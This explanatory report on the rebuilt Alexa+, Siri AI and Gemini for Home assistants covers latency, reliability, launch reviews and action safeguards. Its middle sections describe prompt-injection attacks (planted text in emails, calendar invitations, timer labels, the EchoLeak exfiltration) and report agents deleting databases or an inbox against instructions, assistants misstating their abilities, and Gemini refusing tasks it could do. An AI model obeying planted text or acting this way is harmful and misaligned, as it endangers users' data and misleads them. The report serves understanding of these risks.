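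Checking for errors also takes time. If each of the three tool calls in the flight question succeeds 95% of the time, the whole request succeeds about 86% of the time. If a further model pass after each call caught and corrected half the errors, the rate would rise to about 93%, but three passes of 0.7 seconds would lengthen the reply from 6.6 seconds to 8.7, plus the time to redo whatever had failed. Engineers could halve the failures or cut the wait by a third, but each change would undo part of the other's benefit. This may help explain why Amazon's team got the assistant working correctly first and then found it too slow to release.

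Speed and accuracy don't always conflict. In the Qualcomm tests, the early searches also made the small model better at choosing tools, probably because it already had the results when it decided. Shorter prompts and clearer tools helped Alexa+ with both. Faster chips and better small models also allow more accuracy in the same response time than in 2024.

Some work can also happen after the reply. When Rupanagudi asked Alexa to tell him if his dog had not been fed by noon, Alexa had to acknowledge the request within a couple of seconds but could check the camera later. This works well for a reminder, but an assistant that says "done" before a restaurant has answered a booking request will sometimes be wrong.

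## What can go wrong when an assistant acts?

If an assistant wrongly reports that it has booked a table, the diner can phone the restaurant, but other mistakes are harder to fix. Amazon, Apple and Google wanted their new assistants to send messages, spend money and work inside other companies' apps, so they had to decide which actions to allow and when the assistants should check with the user first.

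### From a light to a front door

Actions differ mainly in how easily the user can undo them and in what a mistake costs in the meantime.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Likely cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a light | Yes, at once | A few seconds |
| Draft a message | Yes, by deleting it | A few seconds |
| Send a message | Hardly, once someone has read it | Anything from nothing to a leaked secret |
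| Buy something | Often, by cancelling or returning it | Time, and sometimes the full price |
| Delete photos | Only if the app keeps a copy | Pictures nobody can replace |
| Unlock a front door | Yes, but not what happened while it was open | Possibly a burglary |

An error rate that is acceptable for one kind of request can be too high for another. Suppose a household makes 500 requests of each kind in a year and the assistant gets 99% of them right. Switching the wrong light five times would be a minor annoyance, but sending five messages to the wrong person could cause real trouble, and a lock that opened by mistake five times a year would be unacceptable.

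Even counting only lost time, a wrong light might waste five seconds and a wrong purchase half an hour, which is 360 times as long. If lights fail 1% of the time, only one order in 36,000 could go wrong before purchases wasted more time per request. People would accept a worse rate than that, since ordering by voice also saves more time than turning on a lamp that way.

The same command can be harmless in one house and expensive in another. "Turn off the plug in the garage" may switch off a lamp or a freezer full of food, and the assistant sends the same signal in both cases.

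### Misreading an honest request

An assistant can do damage by misunderstanding its user. Apple (2026) gave several examples in a filing to the European Commission in May. In one, from Microsoft, an agent deleted an entire database table after a user asked it to delete a single record. In another, Cursor, an agent that writes software, ran into a minor technical problem and deleted a company's main database and its backups in nine seconds. The company could not operate for 30 hours.

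Apple chose these cases to show how dangerous an agent with wide access can be, because it was opposing draft rules that would make Google open Android to rival assistants. Neither case involved a voice assistant.

A voice assistant can also mishear and send Dan a text meant for Dad. The older assistants made such mistakes too, but each request ran one prepared action, which the user could often interrupt, for example by hanging up a call to the wrong person. A rebuilt assistant can string several actions together and may finish them all before it speaks.

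### Obeying somebody else's text

In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides an instruction in something the assistant will read, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation, and the assistant obeys it. This can happen even when the user's request is clear.

The older design carried little risk of this. Siri could read out a calendar entry, but it chose actions by matching only the user's own words. A language model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email as one sequence of tokens, and it can act on an instruction anywhere in it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source.

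Willison coined the term prompt injection, after an older attack called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into, say, the name box of a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the typed text to the database separately. They have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from other text in a language model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Apple quotes in its filing, thinks "there's a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated".

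In *Secure your app*, a June 2026 talk for app developers, Apple engineers described the effects of planted text. It can change the details of an action the user wanted, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. It can also change the action itself, so that an assistant asked to summarise an email opens a malicious web page and passes on the email's contents.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that text planted in calendar invitations could lead Google's Gemini to operate smart home devices such as lights and windows. The researchers had told Google, which added protections. Fox News reported that a team at RSAC Research manipulated Apple's on-device model in 76 of 100 tests. The team told Apple in October 2025, and Apple later strengthened its defences in iOS 26.4.

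The strongest models are vulnerable too. Apple cites a March 2026 study by researchers from several leading AI companies and Carnegie Mellon University, in which each of the 13 models tested sometimes followed instructions planted in ordinary emails, documents or code. The models may have differed a good deal in how often they did so.

Ordinary mistakes affect users more or less at random, but an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works and then send it to a million people. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, and calls 95% a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

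### Why the personalised Siri was exposed

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three abilities: reading private data, taking in text that a stranger could have written, and sending information out. If an assistant has all three, a stranger can email it and have it look up something private and pass it on. Removing any one ability blocks this kind of theft, because the assistant then never reads the stranger's instruction, has no private data to steal, or cannot send out what it finds.

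Apple's engineers broaden the last ability, sending information, to include any action with side effects, because an attacker may want to spend the user's money or delete their photos.

An assistant can leak data even through a feature that doesn't seem to send anything. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. They showed that a single email could plant instructions that Copilot later carried out when its user asked about something else. The stolen data left through an image that the software loaded automatically, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*.

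The personalised Siri needed all three abilities. To answer the question about the mother's flight, it had to search the user's mail, which is private but can include messages from anyone who knows the address. Apple had also promised that Siri would act inside apps. An attacker might be able to make Siri give the wrong flight time just by sending a fake itinerary, without any hidden instruction.

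Siri AI has the same combination. When Apple unveiled it, a presenter asked it to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri took the schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, drafted an invitation and prepared to send it to a group chat. Other people had written the web page and some of the messages, and private information could have leaked through the group chat.

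Apple could hardly leave out any of the abilities. Without private data, Siri would not be personalised. Apple could have limited it to messages from the user's contacts, but flight confirmations usually come from airlines and travel agents. The actions were therefore the easiest part to restrict.

### Was this why Apple was late?

On 8 March 2025, the day after Apple announced the delay, Willison wrote on his blog, "I have a hunch that this delay might relate to security." He pointed out that the promised features combined private data, tools and messages from strangers. He had warned about this risk to personal assistants in November 2023 and had seen nothing since to suggest that anyone had solved it.

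Apple has never confirmed this, and Robby Walker and Craig Federighi both blamed quality problems. When Willison commented on 14 March on the success rates Walker gave, he guessed that reliable results were much harder to get from the small models that fit on a phone, and he did not repeat his earlier hunch.

Some indirect evidence supports the hunch. Apple's on-device model was still fairly easy to manipulate in autumn 2025, so a Siri that could read email and act in apps would probably have been vulnerable if Apple had released it in spring 2025. Apple's engineers also said in 2026 that they had used some of the protections described in their talk when designing Siri AI, so they must have worked on the problem at some point. But none of this shows that security affected the decision in March 2025, because features that failed at least a fifth of the time were reason enough to wait.

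Apple did cite security for a different delay, that of Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. It argued in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, would force it to give other companies' assistants direct access to private data and control over apps. It added that researchers had shown that AI systems could be hijacked. Apple had offered to build an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to handle requests from rival assistants, and to introduce it over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

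A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the law stopped Apple from launching new products, and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to Newsday (2026). Because Apple has a commercial interest in keeping rivals away from its best features, its statements in this dispute are poor evidence of what worried it a year earlier.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Apple's engineers recommend starting with protections that run as fixed code, because developers can check what such code guarantees. Other protections depend on how the model behaves. For example, developers can use special tags to mark outside text as untrusted, a method called spotlighting. This helps, but an attacker may find wording that makes the model ignore the tags.

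The most familiar safeguard is to ask the user before acting. Apple's example in the talk is an app that orders tea. The app's code intercepts the model's command to place the order and lets it through only if the user confirms. Putting this check in code matters because a rule that exists only as text in the model's input can disappear or be overridden by other text. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox of a director at Meta, who had told it to wait for confirmation. According to Apple, the agent had lost the instruction.

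Confirmation is useful, but confirming every action would make simple requests too slow. If a user asked for the kitchen light, the assistant would ask, "Do you want me to turn on the kitchen light?", and the user would have to say yes. On the latency budget worked out earlier, with two seconds for the question and half a second for the answer, the light would come on after about six seconds instead of two, long enough for most people to walk to the switch.

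Confirmation is also harder by voice than on a screen, because the assistant has to read out the details that might be wrong. A phone can show 20 groceries at once, while a speaker would need a minute or more to list them. Asking only "Shall I place the order?" is quicker, but doesn't let the user check that the basket contains the right milk.

People who have to answer too many questions will probably stop thinking about the answers. Apple describes a survey in which 205 people decided what data an AI agent could use. Nobody gave appropriate permissions across all the types of data, and 90% allowed more than the agent needed. When an agent falsely claimed to need something, 78% agreed. The survey covered access to data rather than single actions, and Apple used it to criticize consent screens. Still, people who have repeatedly approved minor actions, such as turning on lights, may well approve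 a payment without thinking about it.

Siri AI therefore asks for confirmation only when the risk seems high. Apple rates the risk of each standard type of action by its side effects, so deleting photos ranks high. Before Siri runs an action, the system combines this rating with what is happening on the device to decide whether to ask.

Apple's engineers use a brewing timer to show why a fixed risk rating isn't enough. A timer seems harmless, but planted text could cause the model to write a malicious instruction in its label. If the user later asks for a list of timers, the model reads the label and may obey it. Apple's system can ask for confirmation in a situation like that and still set an ordinary egg timer without asking. But users cannot easily predict when Siri will ask, and if the system underestimates a risk, they get no chance to refuse.

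Limiting permissions avoids some of these questions. Siri can require the owner to unlock the phone before a sensitive action, so a thief can't use Siri to perform that action on a locked phone. For a standard action, developers can make this rule stricter than Apple's default but not looser. Amazon has long required a spoken PIN before Alexa will unlock a door. Both checks are a nuisance to people whose hands are full, the kind of people a voice assistant should help.

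Users can also reduce what an assistant sees. Four days after Apple released Siri AI to the public, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published a guide, *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026). Developers can go further and remove sensitive details before text reaches the model. Withholding information prevents an assistant from leaking it but also from using it, so Siri can't find a flight number in a user's email if it has no access to that email.

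Limiting an assistant to a fixed list of actions or apps, such as the App Intents that Siri AI depends on, prevents unexpected actions, but the assistant then can't do anything that isn't on the list. A spending limit caps the loss from any one mistake, though a wrong purchase below the limit still goes through.

The remaining approach is to make more actions reversible. An app can keep deleted photos for a few weeks, and an email service can hold a message for a few seconds before sending it. This works only if the user notices the mistake, so the assistant also needs to keep a clear record of what it did. Reversibility is little use against theft, because nobody can take back a password that a stranger has already read.

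### How far each company lets its assistant go

There is little evidence that fear of such accidents delayed a launch, but that fear clearly influenced what Apple and Google released and how quickly they expanded it.

Amazon made the boldest early promises. When it unveiled Alexa+ in February 2025, it said the assistant would book restaurants, call an Uber, order takeaways and shop for groceries. If an oven broke, Alexa+ would find a repairer through the website Thumbtack, arrange the visit and report back, all without supervision. In shopping, Amazon has an advantage over Apple and Google because it runs the shop, so it can cancel a mistaken order before the parcel leaves or take the goods back. A mistaken ride or repair booking is harder to undo because it involves another company and a driver or repairer who may already be on the way.

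Google limits its task automation on Android phones to a list of apps. The feature opens an app on a virtual screen, taps through it as a person would and stops just before checkout so that the user can confirm. It began in March 2026 with six apps for rides and food. According to *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026), the list that Google sends to phones had grown to 114 apps by 12 November, with 20 more in testing. Google also checks each app's signing certificate so that a counterfeit cannot take its place.

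Siddiqui asked Gemini to order food in India through Zomato, which is on the list. Gemini found the restaurant and the dish, chose the right portion size, added a free dessert and left the payment to him. It could not use Swiggy, a rival service that is not on the list. Even some listed apps, including Microsoft Word and Outlook, did not yet work with the feature. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* that the version for the UK, India and Japan is a beta for adults with certain recent phones.

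Google gives its assistant more freedom in a separate feature called Tasks, which runs on Google's servers. Tasks started in May 2026 as Gemini Spark, for paying subscribers (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). In November Google made it free in six countries (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Josh Woodward, the Google executive in charge of the Gemini app, asked Tasks to arrange a car service. It phoned two dealerships at once, waited on hold, booked an appointment and added it to his calendar in under five minutes. It also bought him a charger and found a discount code.

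Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes Gemini's safeguards. Each account has its own isolated virtual machine, and filters check for planted instructions. Google designed Gemini to pause before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". Users can set a firm spending limit, and receipts go to Google Wallet. When Gemini phones a business, it discloses that it is an AI. The business can opt out of these calls, which matters because a mistaken appointment wastes its time as well as the customer's.

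Woodward admitted that testing had not eliminated all mistakes. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* advises people not to use Spark for tasks they find sensitive. It also warns that they may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline, which limits the protection that confirmation offers.

Siri AI does less, and Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* described it in June 2026 as focused more on gathering information. In Apple's examples, it found and played a podcast recommended in a message, and added camping tips from an email to a packing list in Notes. If Siri gets either wrong, the user loses a minute at most. At the same event, Federighi said it was "very early days" for agents that carry out long tasks.

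| Assistant | What it may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | Book restaurants, order rides and food, shop, arrange repairs | Depends largely on the services Amazon has connected |
| Google's task automation on phones | Fill a basket or set up a ride inside an app | 114 listed apps; the user completes the order |
| Tasks in Gemini | Phone businesses, book appointments, buy things | Pauses before critical steps; optional spending limit |
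| Siri AI | Find personal information, draft messages, act inside apps | Only actions that developers have declared; asks when the risk seems high |

The order of the table does not show which company is most careful. Siri AI can read a lot of private data, so a planted instruction could do harm even though Siri can't call a taxi without a taxi company's help. Siri's short list of actions may also mean that Apple hasn't finished. Apple plans to give Siri more control of Apple's own apps, but not until spring 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026).

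## How well do the released versions work?

Amazon, Apple and Google all released their assistants with faults they knew about. To limit the damage, each company called its product a test, gave people access gradually and held some features back. Amazon and Apple also let customers return to the old assistant.

| Assistant | Label | How customers got it | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | Early Access, until February 2026 in the United States | By invitation | Yes |
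| Siri AI | Beta, still in December 2026 | By turning it on in the iPhone's settings | Yes, to "Siri Classic" |
| Gemini for Home | Early access | By invitation, and later by opting in | None |

Apple tested Siri AI on volunteers over the summer. Developers who installed an early version of iOS 27 in June 2026 had to join a waiting list, although the reviewer in PhoneArena's *Siri AI disappoints so far* got access the same day. Members of the public could install a test version in July. Stinson (2026) reports in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* that iPhone owners still had to turn Siri AI on themselves after the September release. To switch back, they turn Siri off, turn it on again and choose the old version.

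Google's terms are stricter. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, once one person accepts the new assistant, it serves everyone in the home and takes over any compatible device added later, and the home cannot return to Google Assistant. The first American users who accepted therefore enrolled their whole households in a test. Alexander (2025) told them in *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* that they were "a crucial part of building it".

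The same number of faults would probably produce more complaints about Google's assistant than about the other two. Users who dislike Alexa+ or Siri AI can go back to the old assistant without telling anyone, but those who dislike Gemini for Home can only put up with it, complain or buy another speaker.

### What Alexa+ launched without

When the first customers got Alexa+ at the end of March 2025, it lacked much of what Amazon had shown a month earlier. The Washington Post obtained internal documents about the missing features, and Engadget's *Alexa+ is out, but missing a lot of features Amazon demoed* summarises them.

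| Feature | At launch |
|---|---|
| Order an Uber | Available |
| Identify objects | Available |
| Draft emails | Available |
| Order a takeaway through Grubhub | Missing |
| Order groceries | Missing |
| Suggest gifts | Missing |
| Make up a story for children | Missing |
| Recognise family members by camera and remind them of chores | Missing |
| Work in a web browser | Missing |

The documents suggested that many of the missing features would take another two months or longer. Amazon said the features did not yet meet its standards for public release.

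Amazon had an obvious reason to hold back features that spend money. Its decision to hold back gift ideas and children's stories is more surprising, because chatbots had been producing both since 2022. Amazon may have worried about what a model would say to a child, or that Alexa+ would recommend products its shop did not sell. The second worry would have been reasonable, since Kevin Roose found in a 2025 New York Times review that Alexa+ invented shopping recommendations, according to 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri*.

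### What the new assistants can do

The clearest gains are in requests that the old assistants could not have attempted. In *iOS 27 Review*, published on the day of Siri AI's general release, Moren (2026) described asking Siri on a long drive for an old podcast episode about the American Revolution. He did not subscribe to the podcast, but after a pause Siri found the episode and played it. Siri also found the date of a pool party in his wife's text messages and told him who was coming, working out one guest's ambiguous name from the partner's name beside it.

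In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) describes a request similar to the question about the mother's flight. With a holiday booking open on her iPhone, she asked Siri about getting from the airport to the resort. The answer was in a group chat in another app, where a friend had written that the transfer was free. Siri found the message, and Persaud then had it open a new message so she could check with her friend that the transfer was booked.

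Siri AI had looked less dependable in June, when reviewers tried the first test version. On an iPhone 15 Pro Max, it gave PhoneArena's reviewer the closing prices of three shares, but it missed an appointment in his calendar, answered some questions wrongly and seemed slow. The reviewer does not give a cause, but this was the first day, and the index that Siri searches may have been incomplete.

Other testers had better results that month. A Cult of Mac writer repeated Apple's three biggest demonstrations with his own data and found that nearly all his requests worked as well as Apple's. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* describes a test of Siri AI using requests from the original 2010 Siri demonstration, which took place before Apple bought the company behind it. Siri AI easily found a romantic Italian restaurant near the writer's office, which Apple's earlier versions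 had never done for him.

He next asked for a table for two at 7:30 the following evening. On some attempts, Siri said it could not book a table and offered to add the dinner to his calendar or phone the restaurant. On others, it added the dinner to his calendar first, then offered to phone. Someone who missed that final offer could arrive at the restaurant without a reservation.

Tom's Guide tested Siri on an iPhone 17 Pro for *I spent a week with Siri AI*. Siri turned emails into calendar entries with the right details and correctly compared the efficiency of two electric cars using reviews on the magazine's website. It often had trouble with follow-up questions, and it could not order a coffee and a doughnut, which Gemini had done on a Samsung phone through the delivery app DoorDash in just over two minutes.

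By July, several reviewers were enthusiastic. *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* (Christoffel, 2026) followed more than a month of using the test version. In *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*, Sparks (2026) agreed with the journalist Joanna Stern, who had judged it very good after a week. In *The New Siri AI*, the blogger Benjamin Mayo called it "reliably intelligent", though he also mentioned bugs and glitches.

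Federico Viticci was more critical. In Viticci (2026), *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, he wrote that he had spent his first weeks trying to replace Codex, OpenAI's software agent, with Siri AI, which he decided was the wrong test. He thought Siri had become dramatically better at what people already used it for, and it could now set several timers from one command. But he often got an error message that did not explain what had gone wrong. According to passages quoted in *Siri AI Beta* (2026), a spoken question sometimes failed but worked when he typed it a few seconds later.

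The reviewers partly disagree because they wanted different things. Christoffel describes himself as a casual user who mostly uses AI in place of search, while Viticci works with agents all day. In his September review, *iOS and iPadOS 27* (2026), Viticci still rated Apple's models below the competition but welcomed Siri AI because it is built into the phone and can use the owner's data and apps.

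Alexa+ also gained real abilities. Del Rey (2025), in *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, used it for a few weeks on an Echo Show 8, a speaker with an eight-inch screen. The new assistant conversed far better than the old Alexa, and ordering an Uber worked perfectly. It also found him the cheapest tickets for a football match, but this took four minutes of talking, and he wondered whether his phone would have been quicker. It could not book the sushi restaurant he wanted because the restaurant did not use OpenTable, which was then Amazon's only reservation partner.

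Gemini for Home has become good at handling loosely worded requests. The tester in *Google Home Speaker Review*, who has two thermostats, could ask for 75 degrees in the living room "and upstairs too", and Gemini set both. But when the tester asked for the air conditioning without specifying a unit, Gemini turned on the upstairs one without asking which to use. PiunikaWeb (2026), which collected user reports in April, found that the happiest customers were people who mostly asked general questions or played media.

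Google's new speaker, released in June 2026, got mixed reviews. T3's *Google Home Speaker review* calls it a serious advance on Google's earlier speakers but lists "faults and bugs" in Gemini. Pickr's *Google Home Speaker reviewed* complains that the conversation can be "infuriatingly obtuse". *Google Home Speaker Speaker Review* (2026), a test-lab report from August, found that the microphone picked up commands very well even across a noisy room, so it is probably not the cause of these problems.

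These reviews are better evidence of what an assistant can do than of how reliably it does it. Reviewers focus on new features and usually try each request once or twice, which is too few times to reveal the small failure rates that matter for a morning alarm.

### What got worse

Many complaints concern requests that people had made every day for years. Roose wrote that Alexa+ was "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks" and too unreliable to recommend. It ignored him when he tried to cancel an alarm. Alexa+ told Del Rey that Spotify was playing when it was not, and he gave up after looking for the right setting for about ten minutes.

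User accounts from the following year are similar. Trock (2026), in *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered*, collected several in June:

- One user asked for the address of the local post office and got that of a law firm in the next town. The error was repeatable.
- The same user asked Alexa to turn on a light connected to a smart plug, and Alexa could not find any of the ten smart plugs in the house.
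- Another had always had Alexa turn off the lights in the morning, and now had to ask several times.
- When that user asked Alexa to turn off a light in ten minutes, it kept creating and confirming a routine without ever running it.

In November 2026 a German reviewer, Martin Thalberg, went back to the old Alexa after a week with Alexa+. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he wrote that lights took ages to respond and that Alexa+ confused rooms and devices. Once, when he named a lamp and a brightness, it tried to turn up the heating. Customers had been using Alexa+ for about 19 months by then, but for only six in Germany, and some of his trouble could be specific to the German version.

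Gemini for Home drew the same complaint about lights. PiunikaWeb describes a light that used to come on within five seconds of the request. After the switch to Gemini, the speaker acknowledged the command and then did nothing for 20 to 40 seconds. A long-time user at Android Authority found that the wrong speaker kept answering. On a day with 10 to 15 commands, the nearest speaker answered only two or three. Sometimes all the speakers listened and none replied.

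This writer also missed Google Assistant's predictable replies. It had given the weather in the same form every day, so he knew how long it would talk and when the useful part would come. Gemini's wording varies, which is a nuisance for someone who only wants the temperature.

Siri AI's users had some of these problems too. Stinson quotes a shopper who successfully used Siri to tick items off a grocery list, then asked it to read out the rest. Siri missed some items, and the shopper found out only at home. Repeating the request later gave the same incomplete list. Others complained that Siri AI failed to turn on lights, struggled with their accents, or would not read messages aloud unless they unlocked the phone. The unlocking requirement may be a security rule, not a fault.

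Some of these faults are older than the upgrades. Persaud found that her iPhone often answered when she was talking to her Apple Watch, and she had had the same trouble with the previous Siri. Google Assistant had also been getting less reliable on speakers before Gemini replaced it. Tom's Guide's *Google apologizes and promises 'major improvements' in response to Home speaker debacle* reports that Google's Anish Kattukaran publicly apologised for this. According to Android Authority, complaints about misunderstood commands and unresponsive devices reached a record level in July, months before Google began rolling out Gemini for Home.

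Whether a new assistant seems worse than the old one therefore depends on which year's version people compare it with. A Google customer who compares Gemini with the Assistant of 2019 may see a steep decline, while one who compares it with the Assistant of summer 2025 may see little change or even an improvement. Kattukaran told Android Authority that Google had not wanted to keep applying "band-aid" fixes to a decade-old system. Del Rey thought the old Alexa had also deteriorated over the years, and his family had mostly stopped using it.

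The number of complaints is also a poor guide to how common the faults are. Early in 2026, Android Authority (2026) counted hundreds of dissatisfied Google Home users on Reddit. If a million homes had Gemini, a thousand complaints could mean that one home in a thousand had trouble and all of those owners posted, or that half the homes had trouble and one in 500 of their owners posted. Complaints are more useful for showing which faults exist, especially when strangers with different assistants describe the same one. Users of all three assistants report slow or failed light commands.

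### Assistants that misdescribe themselves

The new assistants can be wrong about their own abilities, a fault that hardly existed in the old design. Del Rey's Echo Show displayed a suggestion that Alexa could help him find a new place for lunch, but when he asked, Alexa+ said it could not. In March 2026, Android Authority's *Google swears that fixes are on the way for these Home glitches* (2026) reported that Gemini for Home could have the same problem. Viticci saw the opposite error in the test version of Siri AI, which claimed abilities it did not have.

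Older assistants attempted any request that matched an intent and apologised for the rest. A rebuilt assistant answers questions about its abilities as it answers any other, by writing a likely reply, so it can deny having a tool that is on its list or offer one that isn't. The user then misses a feature or wastes time on one the assistant lacks. They may also be left with a wrong idea of what it can do and never ask again.

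Thalberg wrote that he would rather hear the old Alexa admit it did not know how to help than use a system that misunderstood simple commands. Apple's interim Siri, which had some of the new AI features but not the personalised ones, had already shown in January 2025 that attempting an answer could be worse than declining to give one. MacRumors' *Siri Gives Eagles 33 False Super Bowl Wins in Basic Knowledge Test* (2025) describes a test in which it credited one American football team with 33 championships it had not won. John Gruber then put a sports question to both versions, and the newer one did much worse. The older Siri did not answer but gave him a list of web links, the first of which had an accurate, if partial, answer.

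### What the companies repaired

Google has published the most detailed record of its repairs. Besides the fixes to alarms and music mentioned earlier, the updates around the turn of the year fixed a fault that made Gemini say it couldn't find recent news, according to Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions*. Gemini also began using YouTube Music for podcasts when a user had chosen it. In May 2026 Google loosened its safeguards so that adults could more easily get a cocktail recipe, and in June it made Gemini better at filtering out background conversation.

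Some repairs took several attempts. Google announced faster alarms or timers on 28 April, 11 May and 27 May. In early March it promised to stop Gemini refusing tasks it could do. At the end of May it said it had "reduced instances" of this, which suggests that some remained. Google warns in the release notes that it produces them with Gemini's help and that they may need correcting.

A release note is good evidence that a fault existed but weaker evidence that it has been fixed. ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* reports that, after many of these repairs, people still complained about alarms, automations and basic questions. Some said that tasks Google Assistant used to handle reliably now worked inconsistently. Kattukaran told users in June that the team's work was still in progress.

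Apple has had less time. According to Stinson, iOS 27.2 added Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese to Siri AI, which had launched only in English, and improved its memory of users' preferences and past conversations. Persaud's main complaint in November was that Siri sometimes opened, took her question and then didn't answer. This could be the same fault that gave Viticci unexplained error messages in July, now without the message, or it could be a new one.

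Amazon's progress is harder to follow from outside. Adding the partners that Del Rey listed as missing was clearly a matter of time and contracts, and Amazon has since added some. The basic faults seem more persistent. Roose's trouble with an alarm in 2025 and Thalberg's with a lamp in 2026 both involved requests that the old Alexa had handled well. But Roose and Thalberg used different equipment, so their reports don't show that Amazon failed to fix any particular fault.

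### What the companies' figures leave out

In July 2025 Amazon told Del Rey that millions of people had access to Alexa+, and by the end of Early Access in the US tens of millions had it. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, told him that feedback was "overwhelmingly positive" and that customers were using traditional features such as music more than before. Google said in March 2025 that millions of people had switched to Gemini on their phones. None of the three companies seems to have published how many customers went back to an old assistant.

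The millions with access to Alexa+ could include households that accepted an invitation, tried it for an afternoon and returned to the old version, so that figure doesn't measure use. Rising use is better evidence, but it could also come from failed requests. If someone now has to ask three times before the lights go off, a simple count rises from one request to three. Amazon could have separated repeated requests from successful ones, but Panay did not give Del Rey any numbers.

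Satisfaction figures improve when dissatisfied people leave. If 80 of 100 customers like a new assistant and half of the other 20 switch back to the old one, 80 of the remaining 90 like it. Satisfaction has then risen from 80% to 89% without any change to the product.

Opt-out rates would help, but they would be hard to interpret. A low rate might mean that people were content or that they had never found the setting. A high rate for Siri AI would include people who opted out because they did not want it to read their messages, regardless of what they thought of its answers. The rate for Gemini for Home would be zero because Google does not let anyone opt out.

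### Did Apple's wait buy reliability?

In 2025, while Apple was still working on Siri, 9to5Mac suggested that the troubled launch of Alexa+ might justify Apple's slower pace. Siri AI later got better reviews than Alexa+. Moren, Viticci and Persaud found it much better than the Siri it replaced, whereas Roose could not recommend Alexa+. Del Rey thought Alexa+ was "pretty good" and said he might have called it very good if Amazon had released it soon after announcing it in 2023.

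But the wait may have contributed little to Siri AI's success. Apple released it nearly eighteen months after Alexa+ reached its first customers, and language models improved for everybody in that time. Siri AI also attempts less, so it has fewer opportunities to fail. It cannot book a restaurant or order groceries unless an app's developer has made this possible. Its users can usually check an answer on the screen in their hand, while many Alexa users are across the room from the device.

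Apple has no obvious advantage on everyday requests, where reliability matters most. In November 2026, users of both Apple's and Amazon's assistants were complaining about lights. The comparison is a little unfair to Apple, because Siri AI had been out for less than two months and Apple still called it a beta, while Amazon's product had been on sale for nine months. But Apple said it had taken longer than Amazon because it wanted to release something people could count on.

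Apple's customers could keep using the old Siri for timers and music while Amazon's early users dealt with ignored alarms. Amazon's users had volunteered, though, and could switch back. Amazon could also find problems in real homes, where people have ten smart plugs and odd names for their lamps. Apple had to find such problems with employees and a summer of volunteers.

Waiting probably gave Apple's customers a better first version without making Siri AI more dependable at simple tasks than Alexa+ was by then. The evidence on dependability is thin, mostly complaints. Loup Ventures asked the old assistants the same 800 questions in 2019. A similar test of the new ones, with each question repeated several times, would give a much firmer answer, but nobody seems to have published one.

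## Was it the technology or the companies?

Difficult engineering problems explain much of the delay, but many people who worked on these assistants blamed their employers for weak in-house language models, feuding teams and executives who announced products too early. Others have pointed to running costs, privacy limits and regulators. Google's record helps test most of these explanations, because the company makes some of the world's strongest models and still needed years to replace Google Assistant.

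### Weak models

Amazon and Apple both tried to build their new assistants on their own models, and both ended up relying partly on another company's.

In June 2024 former employees told Goldman that the model behind the new Alexa was far from the best available. It was larger than Meta's Llama 3, with 100 billion parameters to Llama 3's 70 billion, but Amazon had trained it on 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. For fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks, Amazon had about 1 million examples, only half of them good, while Meta had used 10 million. A researcher blamed Amazon's insistence on labelling data with its own staff, who were slow. He also said that most of the team's chips were an older Nvidia model. An Amazon spokeswoman called these details dated and said the company had hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

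Amazon had also invested $4 billion in Anthropic, whose Claude models were much better. The former employees said that privacy concerns and internal politics kept the Alexa team from using Claude, but Amazon denied that privacy had ruled Claude out. By August 2024, Reuters was reporting that the new Alexa would run mainly on Claude. Access to a strong model did not quickly solve Amazon's problems, and the assistant was still not good enough to launch that November.

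Apple turned to Google's Gemini technology in January 2026. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) gives a reported price of about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with about 1.2 trillion parameters. Apple describes its new models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Its own tests suggest it had been far behind. Apple's graders preferred its new main server model's answers on 64.7% of prompts and the 2025 predecessor's on 8.7%, though some of that gain would have come from a year of general progress.

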